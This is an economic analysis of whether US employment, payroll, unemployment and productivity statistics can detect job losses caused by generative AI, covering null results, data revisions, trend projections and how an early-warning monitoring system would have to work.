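The October 2023 date comes from Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update by ADP's research arm. The first version of the ADP study came out 22 months later, when Fortune (2025) and other outlets covered it on 26 August 2025. Payroll data arrive within months at most, so the research took up nearly all of that delay. Tucker's records take longer to become available, but QWI figures for early 2023 would normally have been public around the end of that year, more than two years before Tucker's paper.

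Officials checking these records in late 2023 would have had little reason to prefer the AI explanation, because a year of weaker hiring in exposed jobs looked much like the end of the pandemic technology boom. The AI explanation became stronger later, as the gap between exposed and other jobs kept growing after the boom had ended and interest rates had started to fall.

Another reason the CPS was slow to show a gap is that its sample includes few people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. Meng and Chen calculate that, from November 2022 to June 2025, the survey could reliably have detected only a gap of about 11% or more. Their CPS estimate for that period was under 2% and indistinguishable from zero, while QWI already showed a significant gap. From July 2025 to September 2026 the CPS gap was about 12%. It came from slower growth, since the number of young people in exposed occupations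 had hardly changed since 2022. The CPS result also depends on the method. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the gap shrank to 2% and was no longer significant, whereas the QWI gap persisted under the same weighting.

Richardson's figures for July 2026 show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs fell 3% over the year, the 34th monthly decline in a row, while their employment in the least exposed jobs did not change. The difference was larger among 26- to 30-year-olds, whose employment fell 2.1% in exposed jobs and rose 1.8% in the least exposed. AI may be starting to affect people with more experience. A simpler explanation is that the beginners firms did not hire in 2023 would now be in their late twenties, so the shortage is moving up the age range with them.

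## What can national employment statistics confirm or rule out?

National statistics show no large loss of jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. They are too imprecise to rule out a relative fall of up to about 5%, and they show little about small groups such as workers in their early twenties, whose numbers have fallen in payroll and tax records. Their main strength is coverage, because the monthly household survey (CPS) includes the self-employed and the staff of new firms and public bodies, many of whom are missing from private payroll data.

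### The mix of occupations since ChatGPT

The Budget Lab at Yale, an economic policy research centre, uses the CPS to track how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. If employers were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in at-risk occupations should be shrinking. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes the lab's first report, from October 2025, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

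A standard way to measure such change is the dissimilarity index:

index = ½ × sum over all occupations of |share of workers now − share at the start|

Suppose office jobs fall from 30% to 27% of employment, care jobs rise from 20% to 23% and all other jobs stay at 50%. The index is ½ × (3 + 3) = 3%, so 3% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

The lab compared how fast the mix of jobs has changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed after computers and the internet each arrived. It has changed slightly faster this time, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not be the main cause. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed occupations did not rise. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and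 employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The comparison with computers is only mildly reassuring, because computers took decades to transform work and their first three years would also have shown little change. The index can also miss a serious loss in a small occupation. If an occupation that employs 1% of workers lost half its jobs, the index would move by only about half a point. It would not move at all if firms replaced 23-year-old analysts with 35-year-old ones. The lab's researchers acknowledge that their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one.

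### Unemployment among exposed workers

The CPS records the last occupation of unemployed people who have worked before, so economists can check whether unemployment is rising faster in occupations exposed to AI. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) found that between 2022 and early 2025 the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points for the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave the labour force or change occupation within a year.

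This comparison would mislead if something other than AI was hurting the least exposed workers. About 70% of them are men, and their occupations include construction work, which depends heavily on interest rates. If higher interest rates added a percentage point to their unemployment rate while AI added half a point to office workers' rate, the comparison would make AI look harmless.

AI could also eliminate jobs outside the exposed group. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks, which leaves that person time to do some of the others' work, and the firm lets one of the less skilled workers go. The loss then appears in an unexposed occupation. They looked for this effect in industries with many exposed workers, but total employment there had grown steadily since the pandemic.

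They repeated their analysis with five exposure scores. With two of them, both based on language models' ratings of tasks, unemployment rose by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else. The choice of score can therefore determine whether a small effect appears, though none of the five showed a large one.

Massenkoff and McCrory, the Anthropic economists who devised the observed exposure score, compared the unemployment rate of the quarter of workers with the highest scores to that of the 30% who score zero. The gap between the two rates has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that their method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group is around 3%, so the method would detect a doubling to 6%, which they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers".

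One point is a higher bar than it sounds, because many people do not stay unemployed for long. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, put the share who leave unemployment each month, whether for a job or because they stop looking, at 45%. If extra layoffs continue at a steady rate, then:

extra unemployment rate = extra layoffs per month (% of workers) ÷ 0.45

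To keep unemployment among exposed workers one percentage point higher, employers would have to lay off an additional 0.45% of them every month, or more than 5% a year. Extra layoffs of 4% a year would raise their unemployment rate by only about 0.7 points, which the comparison would probably miss.

Meng and Chen repeated the calculation with data through January 2026. They estimated that the gap had widened by 0.21 points (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.58). It widened by 0.31 points over an equally long period starting in November 2015, before employers had generative AI.

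Unemployment by occupation also leaves out graduates looking for a first job, who have no previous occupation. To measure hiring directly, Massenkoff and McCrory matched people's answers from one month to the next and counted the 22- to 25-year-olds who had started a new job. The share starting a job in an unexposed occupation held steady at about 2% a month, while the share starting one in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, beginning in 2024. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the fall was 14% and only just statistically significant. They found no fall among workers over 25.

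Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees, which does not require assigning anyone an occupation. In the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use might be widespread enough to matter, recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly two points, but this wider measure had not risen significantly either.

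### How much job loss could a null result hide?

A null result, meaning a result statistically indistinguishable from zero, can mean that nothing happened or that the estimate is too imprecise to show what did. To tell which, economists look at how large a loss the confidence interval still allows. Meng and Chen compared the CPS evidence with an extreme case they call full conversion, in which employers turn all the time AI saves into job cuts. Workers report saving about 2.2% of their hours, so full conversion would mean roughly 3.5 million fewer US jobs than there would otherwise be.

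For the period they studied, workers saved about 0.36 hours for every hour in which they used AI. An occupation that used AI for 10% of its hours would therefore lose about 3.6% of its jobs under full conversion. In general:

% change in employment ≈ −q × % of hours that involve AI

Here q measures how strongly employment responds to AI use. It is 0 if AI costs no jobs and 0.36 under full conversion.

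Meng and Chen then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment grew about 1.3% more in the more exposed occupations than in the others, with a confidence interval from 5.0% less to 7.6% more. Their figures imply that the share of working hours spent using AI was about 13 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupations. Under full conversion, employment in those occupations should have fallen behind by about 13 × 0.36, or 4.7%, which is just inside the interval. The largest response consistent with the interval is 5.0 ÷ 13, or about 0.39. This is above 0.36, so the data cannot rule out full conversion.

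The central estimate is still that exposed occupations did not fall behind at all, and the upper bound is close to the benchmark. Meng and Chen removed earlier trends in three ways and got upper bounds between 0.37 and 0.39. One of these was low enough to exclude full conversion when they used 499 random resamples of the data, but not when they used almost two million. They also re-estimated a comparison by Bharat Chandar, one of the economists behind the ADP study, and got a less precise bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

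The calculation assumes that an hour of AI use eliminates the same share of jobs in every occupation, and that no other trend affects exposed occupations differently from others. It also assumes that the workers who reported their AI hours in one survey resemble those in the CPS, and that displaced workers do not move into less exposed jobs.

The most doubtful assumption is that AI hours rise in proportion to exposure, so that an occupation with twice the score uses AI for twice the share of its hours. If hours rose 10% more steeply than that, the same data would rule out full conversion. But when Meng and Chen compared 22 broad groups of occupations, hours rose at only about 23% of the proportional rate, likely in part because many people in low-scoring jobs use AI too. If that rate held for individual occupations, the share of hours spent using AI would differ by only about 3 percentage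 points between the two groups, and full conversion would create a gap of about 1%, too small for the CPS to detect. Meng and Chen do not rely on this estimate, because averages for broad groups may not describe the occupations within them.

They also chose which occupations to include and how to weight them after seeing the relevant results. The bound is so close to the benchmark that other reasonable choices might have put it on the other side. A sounder conclusion is that the CPS is too imprecise to settle the question, since its interval ranges from a substantial loss to a substantial gain.

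### Why the household survey is weak on small groups

The CPS samples about 60,000 households a month, which is enough for a national unemployment rate but leaves few people in any narrow group. If a simple random sample included 800 workers in their early twenties in exposed occupations, the estimated number of such workers would have a standard error of about 3.5% (1 ÷ √800), or a margin of error of about 7%. The margin for a change between two separate samples would be about 10%, and an early warning would need to detect much smaller changes.

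Pooling several months helps less than the combined sample size suggests, because about three-quarters of the sample is the same from one month to the next. Each household takes part for four months, leaves for eight and returns for four.

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, did find a change by pooling more months and a wider age group. They scored, from 0 to 100, how much of each occupation's work AI could do as it advanced from chatbots to reasoning models and agents, and compared employment in the first halves of 2023 and 2026. For each standard deviation (about 12 points) that an occupation's score rose, its number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%. The fall came mostly from office and customer service jobs and from workers without a degree. Programmers and other technical workers, who have had most of the public attention, contributed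 little to it.

Total employment in the same occupations did not fall significantly. People under 30 hold about a quarter of those jobs, so an 8% fall among them lowers the total by only about 2%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Unemployment among young people who had worked in these occupations did not rise. That is what one would expect if firms had hired fewer beginners, since beginners have not worked in the occupation before. Total employment and the unemployment rate alone would therefore not have revealed the fall among people under 30.

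Dominski and colleagues found no such pattern in 2017–2022, but they do not claim that AI caused the recent one. Controlling for how much people in each occupation work from home reduced the decline by up to about half. Three-year comparisons ending in 2025 showed a fall of only 3% to 5%. The change was clearest in the CPS more than three years after ChatGPT's release, which limits the survey's use as an early warning.

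The missing October 2025 household survey matters little for measuring slow changes, and Meng and Chen could still use 38 of the 39 months in their unemployment calculation. It is a bigger problem for methods that follow individuals. Counting new job starts requires a person's answers in two consecutive months, so researchers lose the September-to-October and October-to-November comparisons. Anyone tracking people over a full year, as Eckhardt and Goldschlag did, loses the comparisons that would have started or ended in October 2025. If a sudden shock had hit that October, it would first have appeared in November's household figures.

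### First estimates and later corrections

The first payroll figures can change a lot as late replies come in. Scripps News reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and that unemployment fell to 4%. The table below uses data from Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026). The September and October figures and the earlier unemployment rate are calculated from its numbers by subtraction.

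| Measure | Before the November report | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs added in November | +92,000 (forecast) | −6,000 |
| Jobs added in September and October together | About 282,000 | About 147,000 |
| Average monthly gain over the latest three months | 137,000 | 47,000 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.14% | 4.03% |

The combined revision of 135,000 jobs to September and October was more important than the small loss in November. In 2025, a month's figure changed by an average of 53,000 jobs between its first and third estimates, so later revisions could easily turn November's loss into a gain.

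Unemployment could fall in a month of job losses because the two figures come from different surveys, and because the labour force shrank. In the CPS, employment rose by 22,000 in November, but the number of people working or looking for work fell by 178,000. The number of unemployed people therefore fell by 200,000, mostly without a matching rise in employment. Some of those people may have retired or gone back to college, and others may have given up looking. Monthly changes in the labour force are also noisy. A fall in unemployment like this is poor evidence that nobody is losing work to AI.

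Weak payroll growth is not in itself evidence that AI is replacing workers. The monthly payroll survey records jobs by industry, not by occupation or age, so it cannot show whether there are fewer jobs for programmers or for their managers. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Econbrowser, put underlying job growth at 35,000 a month, which it considered close to the pace needed to keep unemployment steady because the labour force is growing so slowly. Weak job growth can therefore reflect a shortage of new workers as well as weak demand for them.

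The largest corrections come once a year, when BLS revises its job counts to match tax records. Its sample of existing employers cannot include firms that have just opened, so until then BLS estimates their jobs with a model based on past openings and closures. In September 2025, BLS announced that its count for March of that year was probably 911,000 jobs too high, or about 0.6%. The final correction, in February 2026, was slightly smaller. The preliminary correction for March 2026 was only 79,000, and *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) notes that tax data due on 2 December could change that figure.

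Finance executives' forecasts for 2026 implied that AI would eliminate about 502,000 jobs, far fewer than the benchmark revision removed from the official job count the year before. If AI had eliminated half a million jobs in the year to March 2025, officials could not have distinguished that loss from ordinary errors in the monthly count. AI could also make those errors larger. If it helps many more people start firms, or puts many existing firms out of business, estimates based on past openings and closures will miss the change until the tax records arrive.

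### Did 18 exposed occupations shrink?

Two claims that national figures already show damage from AI have received wide attention. Parker's *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data* bases one on the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a large BLS survey of employers that counts jobs in each occupation. Between May 2024 and May 2025, combined employment in 18 occupations that BLS had previously identified as highly exposed to AI fell by 0.2%, while overall employment grew by 0.8%. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the health sector, the fall was 1.6%.

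BLS did not design this survey for year-to-year comparisons. Each estimate combines employers' answers from six dates over three years. The May 2024 figures use surveys from November 2021 to May 2024, and the May 2025 figures use surveys from November 2022 to May 2025, so four of the six dates are the same. The reported one-year change therefore depends largely on replacing the answers from November 2021 and May 2022 with those from November 2024 and May 2025. BLS adjusts for changes in firms' total employment, but its information on their mix of occupations can be two and a half years old. A fall that appears between 2024 and 2025 may have happened in 2023, and a sharp cut in early 2025 would show up only in part.

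Leaving out medical secretaries is also questionable. Removing the fastest-growing member of any group lowers the group's growth, and an analyst can identify that member only after seeing the results. The exclusion would be reasonable if AI could not affect medical secretaries, but BLS listed them because their work is highly exposed to AI.

Customer service representatives account for much of the decline, losing about 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%. This part of the claim is the most credible, because Dominski and colleagues found losses among young customer service workers in the CPS, a separate household survey. But the employer survey cannot show whether AI took over the calls or firms moved them abroad.

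Parker also lists larger falls since May 2022, including 26% for credit authorisers and clerks and 21% for broadcast announcers and radio DJs. Some of the hundreds of occupations would have shrunk sharply even without AI, so comparing all of them is a fairer test. Meng and Chen compared the May 2022 and May 2025 estimates, which share no survey dates, for 686 occupations. Among occupations in the same broad group with similar wages, those with observed exposure one standard deviation higher grew 0.7% less, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The standard error would have to be less than half as large for such an estimate to rule out full conversion.

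Comparing occupations across broad groups as well gave a statistically significant shortfall of 2.7%. But the same method gave a shortfall of 1.6% for 2016 to 2019, which was not quite significant, so exposed occupations may have been growing more slowly for years.

### Are 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing?

The other claim comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, explain that the researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend there would be about 33.4 million jobs, but there are only about 31.9 million, so 1.5 million appear to be missing. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. That fits the weekly claims for unemployment benefits,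 which Berger reported were below 200,000 for a second week running in September 2026.

The 33.4 million is a projection, and it is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. The gap is about 4.5% of the projected total and built up over roughly seven years. It would disappear if the underlying growth rate of white-collar employment were about 0.7 percentage points a year lower than the researchers assumed, and halve if the rate were a third of a point lower. Slower growth is plausible because the labour force is growing more slowly than it did before the pandemic, which a trend starting in 2005 cannot account for.

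The report also finds, without relying on a trend, that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are any shortfall that already existed in April 2023 plus the growth that the trend predicts since then.

The fall of 700,000 is the stronger evidence, but its starting point is also open to question. In April 2023 many office employers had only recently stopped hiring at the pace of the pandemic boom, so some of the decline may be a return to normal. The researchers caution that the end of that boom and higher interest rates may explain part of the gap.

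In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. That average includes 2021 and 2022, when employers short of staff were unusually willing to hire beginners, so a comparison with 2019 would be a better test.

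## Would productivity statistics give early warning?

If AI lets firms produce as much with fewer people, output per hour should rise. It was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That equals the average annual growth rate since 1947. But the quarterly figures are so volatile that AI could be adding half a percentage point to annual growth without economists detecting it. Even a clear rise would not show whether anyone had lost work, because firms can use higher productivity to expand.

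Productivity would probably respond late even if BLS measured it perfectly. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a technology with many uses. The technology improves and gets cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it widely, and national productivity and employment change only after that.

### How BLS calculates output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) defines the measure as:

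output per hour = index of real output ÷ index of hours worked

Real output here is GDP adjusted for price changes, excluding the output of farms, government, non-profits and households, which leaves about 76% of GDP. The hours come mainly from the monthly payroll survey. BLS subtracts paid leave, then uses the CPS to add unpaid overtime and the hours of the self-employed.

Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus hours growth, so an error in either one makes productivity growth wrong too. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts 0.6% too many jobs, as it did for March 2025, hours are about 0.6% too high and output per hour is about 0.6% too low. In March 2026, a month after the final benchmark revision, BLS lowered its estimates of hours for every quarter from Q2 2024 to Q3 2025. The output estimates did not change, so estimated productivity growth rose.

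Revisions to output can be just as large. BLS first put productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8%. In June it cut the figure to 0.3% because output had grown more slowly than first estimated (Quartz, 2026), and in August it raised the figure back to 0.8%. The table compares estimates for the same five quarters published at two dates. The September 2025 estimates come from *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. All figures are annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year.

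| Quarter | Published September 2025 | Published August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| Q3 2024 | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Q1 2025 | −1.8% | −0.9% |
| Q2 2025 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Average | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Productivity growth was close to the 1.5% rate of the 2007–2019 business cycle in the earlier vintage of the data, but appears to have sped up in the later one.

### Layoffs, data centres and total factor productivity

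Output per hour also moves with the business cycle. The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) summarises research arguing that firms panicked in the Great Recession and laid off more people than they needed to. Output per hour therefore grew strongly in 2009, then slowly for a decade while firms gradually rehired. Layoffs caused by AI would produce the same initial jump, so the jump alone cannot show whether AI was the cause.

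Building data centres raises output per hour slightly, whether or not anyone finds AI useful. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of that went on imports, which do not count as US output. The boom therefore raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points, which implies that output per hour rose by roughly 0.2% in two years.

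A year earlier the boom had seemed far more important. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported another calculation by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser. His calculation removed investment in data centres and information technology from GDP but not the imports that supplied much of it. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that the investment boom had added much more to demand than to GDP growth.

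Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to remove the effect of extra equipment. It is the growth in output that growth in labour and capital cannot explain:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × labour growth + capital's share × capital growth)

TFP and output per hour moved in opposite directions in the recession year of 1991. In an archived BLS table, *Private nonfarm business sector*, output fell by 0.9%. Labour input fell by 1.1% and capital grew by 2.9%, so their weighted total rose by 0.1% and TFP fell by 1.0%. Output per hour rose by 1.7% because each remaining worker had more equipment.

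If firms use AI to get more from the same people and machines, total factor productivity (TFP) should rise. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no break in TFP growth as of May 2026. But TFP estimates change whenever output or hours are revised, and estimating the value of capital introduces further errors. TFP estimates also come out later than labor productivity figures. In July 2026, the latest detailed industry figures were for 2024.

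### How long a change of trend takes to detect

Suppose AI raises productivity growth by d percentage points a year. The average of n quarterly growth rates has a standard error of s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation of a single quarter's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a conventional 5% significance test, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80%). Solving for n gives:

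quarters needed = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

The ten quarterly rates in the August release, from the start of 2024 to mid-2026, ranged from −0.9% to 5.2%, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. Those quarters did not include a recession, so the table also shows a more volatile case.

| Rise in yearly growth | Time needed, s = 2.0 | Time needed, s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 125 quarters (31 years) | 196 quarters (49 years) |
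| 1 point | 31 quarters (8 years) | 49 quarters (12 years) |
| 2 points | 8 quarters (2 years) | 12 quarters (3 years) |

The formula assumes that the earlier trend is known exactly, but estimates of it depend on the period used. Growth averaged 1.5% a year in the last business cycle and 2.1% since 1947. If an economist estimated the earlier trend from the 48 quarters of the last cycle, with the same volatility, a one-point rise in trend growth would take about 90 quarters to detect instead of 31.

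It also assumes that quarters are independent of each other. Some measurement errors reverse a quarter later, which would shorten the wait, while business cycles push growth in one direction for years, which would lengthen it. And it assumes that growth rises all at once, although AI's effect would more likely build up gradually.

Other data can shorten the wait. Kahn and Rich found that productivity figures alone were not enough to identify a trend change, so their model adds wages and consumption, which tend to follow productivity in the long run. The model estimates the probability that the economy is in a high-growth period, with trend growth of about 3.0% a year, or a low-growth period, with about 1.3%. The formula above gives a wait of 11 quarters for a difference of 1.7 points. *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), published by the Cleveland Fed, found that the model would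 have detected both the 1997 speed-up and the 2005 slowdown within about two years.

The model has also raised false alarms, mostly around turning points such as the 2007–09 recession. Its results also depend on which version of the data it uses. With data published up to August 2024, it still put the economy in a low-growth period. In November, after the government revised its figures from 2018 onward, the model's estimated probability of high growth was 41%. The revision raised productivity growth since late 2019 by only 0.21 percentage points a year, but raised growth in consumption and pay by more.

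### Computers and the J-curve

Computers took decades to produce a visible gain in productivity. The Cleveland Fed article dates the information technology revolution to the 1970s, but productivity growth slowed in 1973 and stayed slow for more than 20 years.

Productivity growth had a false start in 1992, when output per hour rose by 4.4%, according to annual figures in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. Many commentators thought a new era of faster growth had arrived, but in 1993 the economist Robert Gordon argued that it looked more like an ordinary recovery from recession. Growth fell to 0.2% in 1993 and was 0.7% in 1994. Gordon was right about 1992, but a lasting speed-up began a few years later, and computers did eventually raise productivity.

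Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed one reason for such delays in 2021. Firms have to retrain staff and reorganise work before a new technology pays off, and national statistics leave out most of this investment. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100 of goods an hour. It moves five of them to redesigning its processes around AI, so it sells $9,500 of goods an hour and its measured productivity falls by 5%. After the redesign, all 100 return to production and make $105 an hour each. Measured productivity rises by more than 10%, although the real improvement since the start is 5%. The economists call this a J-curve because measured productivity falls before it rises.

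Furman thinks some firms are at this stage now. In 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he describes firms that have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have not yet increased output. He says most firms have not adopted AI on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have made big gains.

The J-curve is a poor guide for policymakers because it fits almost any figures. Weak productivity growth could mean that firms are investing in reorganisation or that AI isn't very useful. Telling these apart would require data on the hours firms spend adapting to AI, which the official productivity series do not include.

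### Comparing productivity with the time workers say they save

Workers reported that generative AI saved them 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% by the second quarter of 2026. If they had turned all the time saved into extra output, AI would have raised output per hour by about 0.8% over those 18 months.

Output per hour rose by 3.1%. If the underlying trend was the 1.5% a year of the last business cycle, it would have risen by 2.3% anyway, leaving 0.8 points that could be due to AI. That matches the workers' reports almost exactly. But if the trend was the long-run 2.1% a year, output per hour would have risen by 3.2% without AI, leaving no gain to attribute to it. Because of ordinary quarterly volatility, the 3.1% also has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 2.4 points, so the match is not evidence that the reports are right.

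Productivity statistics will probably show a smaller gain than workers report. Workers give only rough estimates, and they don't always use the time they save to produce more. Some work for governments and nonprofits, whose output the statistics exclude.

Furman estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. If so, only about a quarter of the reported time savings has become measured output. His estimate is closer to the average gain of 0.29% over three years that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues.

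### Do the 2025–26 figures show AI at work?

Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the ADP payroll study, thinks productivity statistics do give early warning. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported his view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as the economy entered the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. But BLS now puts growth at 2.1% in 2025, down from 3.0% in 2024, when fewer firms used AI.

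Brynjolfsson has a long-running bet with Gordon that productivity will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from early 2020 to the end of 2029. The terms appear in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay by one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors. Growth averaged 2.1% up to mid-2026, so he can win even if it averages only about 1.2% for the remaining years, which is slower than in the decade before the pandemic. A win would therefore be weak evidence of AI's effect on productivity.

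U.S. productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected 2.8%. But 3.6% is less than one standard deviation above the recent average, and growth was higher in four of the previous ten quarters.

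Furman takes a middle position. In November 2026 he wrote that AI had begun to raise productivity a little, but that the signs were "debatable and not large". He estimated a total gain of half a point, or roughly 0.15 points a year since ChatGPT's release. Confirming a change that small with the formula above would take more than 300 years, so waiting for more of the same quarterly figures will not settle the dispute.

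Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the pickup in productivity mostly reflects changes that began before generative AI spread, though they expect AI to have large effects eventually. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that none of the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 came from total factor productivity (TFP). The Economist, in an article republished by The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, points out that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

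Philip Luck of CSIS, a Washington think tank, offers the most detailed alternative explanation. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, then let their numbers shrink. Output grew at its earlier pace with far fewer added hours, so output per hour rose. To test this, Luck compared industries and found that growth in hours later slowed most in those that had held on to the most workers. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted where growth in hours slowed most or where productivity sped up.

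In the 1990s boom, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year. Luck also cites a San Francisco Fed measure of TFP, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, that grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

This is good evidence against AI as the main cause of the pickup that began in 2023. It is much weaker evidence about 2025 and 2026, because the industry productivity figures end in 2024, when few firms used AI. Luck also describes hours as falling, but BLS figures show them almost flat, down 0.1% in 2024 and up 0.4% in 2025. Slower labour force growth could partly explain the flat hours, even if firms were not hoarding workers.

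The answer matters for public finances. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office began assuming that AI will raise productivity. Luck calculates that if the recent productivity gains prove temporary, the government could need to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

### Workers' share of income

If AI replaces workers, more of the income from production should go to the owners of software and machines. BLS measures the percentage of nonfarm business output that workers receive as pay and benefits. In the second quarter of 2026 this labour share was 52.9%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

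The share depends on three things that BLS publishes separately:

labour share = hourly compensation ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

The labour share's percentage change is therefore roughly the growth in compensation minus the growth in productivity and prices. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, the share fell by 3.4% (3.7 − 2.2 − 4.9), from about 54.7% to 52.9%. Prices contributed more than twice as much to the fall as productivity. Even without productivity growth, the share would have fallen by about 1.2%, because firms raised prices faster than pay. Carollo and colleagues found that the data-centre boom has pushed up the prices of memory chips, and software prices have risen too. So AI may have contributed to the fall by raising prices, even if it replaced no workers.

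The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates capital's rising share of income, the counterpart of labor's falling share, as strong evidence of an economic transformation driven by AI. Only two of its 12 indicators get that rating. But the Lab also describes the rise as a continuation of a long-running trend. That trend began well before generative AI, so one would expect capital's share to keep rising at the old pace even without it.

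The labour share can also miss losses among freelancers. BLS cannot observe how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work, so it assumes the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If AI halved a freelance translator's rates, BLS would still credit her with an employee's hourly pay.

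## What monitoring system would warn policymakers in time?

How early a warning must come depends on how the government would respond. Most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, so someone laid off at the start of January 2027 could claim until early July. According to Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework for AI's effects on work, many states ran benefits on outdated computer systems during the pandemic and took months to set up emergency extensions. If states needed three months to set up a new extension, Congress would have to approve one by the end of March. By then, policymakers would have weekly unemployment claims and two monthly jobs reports covering the period, so existing statistics are probably fast enough to catch a wave of layoffs.

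Retraining programs need early warning because Congress sets most of their budgets for a fiscal year that begins in October, and the courses then last months. A warning in spring 2027 might produce newly trained workers in 2028. Students need even more notice. Someone who starts a four-year computing degree in September 2027 will look for work in 2031, and current statistics can't show what employers will want by then.

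The Federal Reserve can act within weeks, because its rate-setting committee meets eight times a year. But economists generally expect a change in interest rates to take a year or more to have its full effect on jobs. Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, mentioned these "long and variable lags" when he called for faster data, in remarks quoted by the survey company Morning Consult (2026). Lower rates also raise spending across the whole economy, so if employers in one field had stopped hiring beginners, lower rates would help graduates in that field only indirectly.

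A fall in hiring is the hardest case to detect, because it produces no layoff notices and few benefit claims. Most existing trackers cannot pick it up.

### The trackers that already exist

The AI Economic Indicators project at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab is the closest thing the United States has to an early-warning system for AI. Its Canaries Dashboard updates the ADP payroll comparison of young and older workers every month. The project also tracks 12 national indicators of what the Lab calls transformation, meaning explosive growth in which machines and software replace labour so well that adding more of them is enough to drive the economy. In May 2026 the Lab found nothing decisive overall, with no evidence of transformation in seven indicators, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two.

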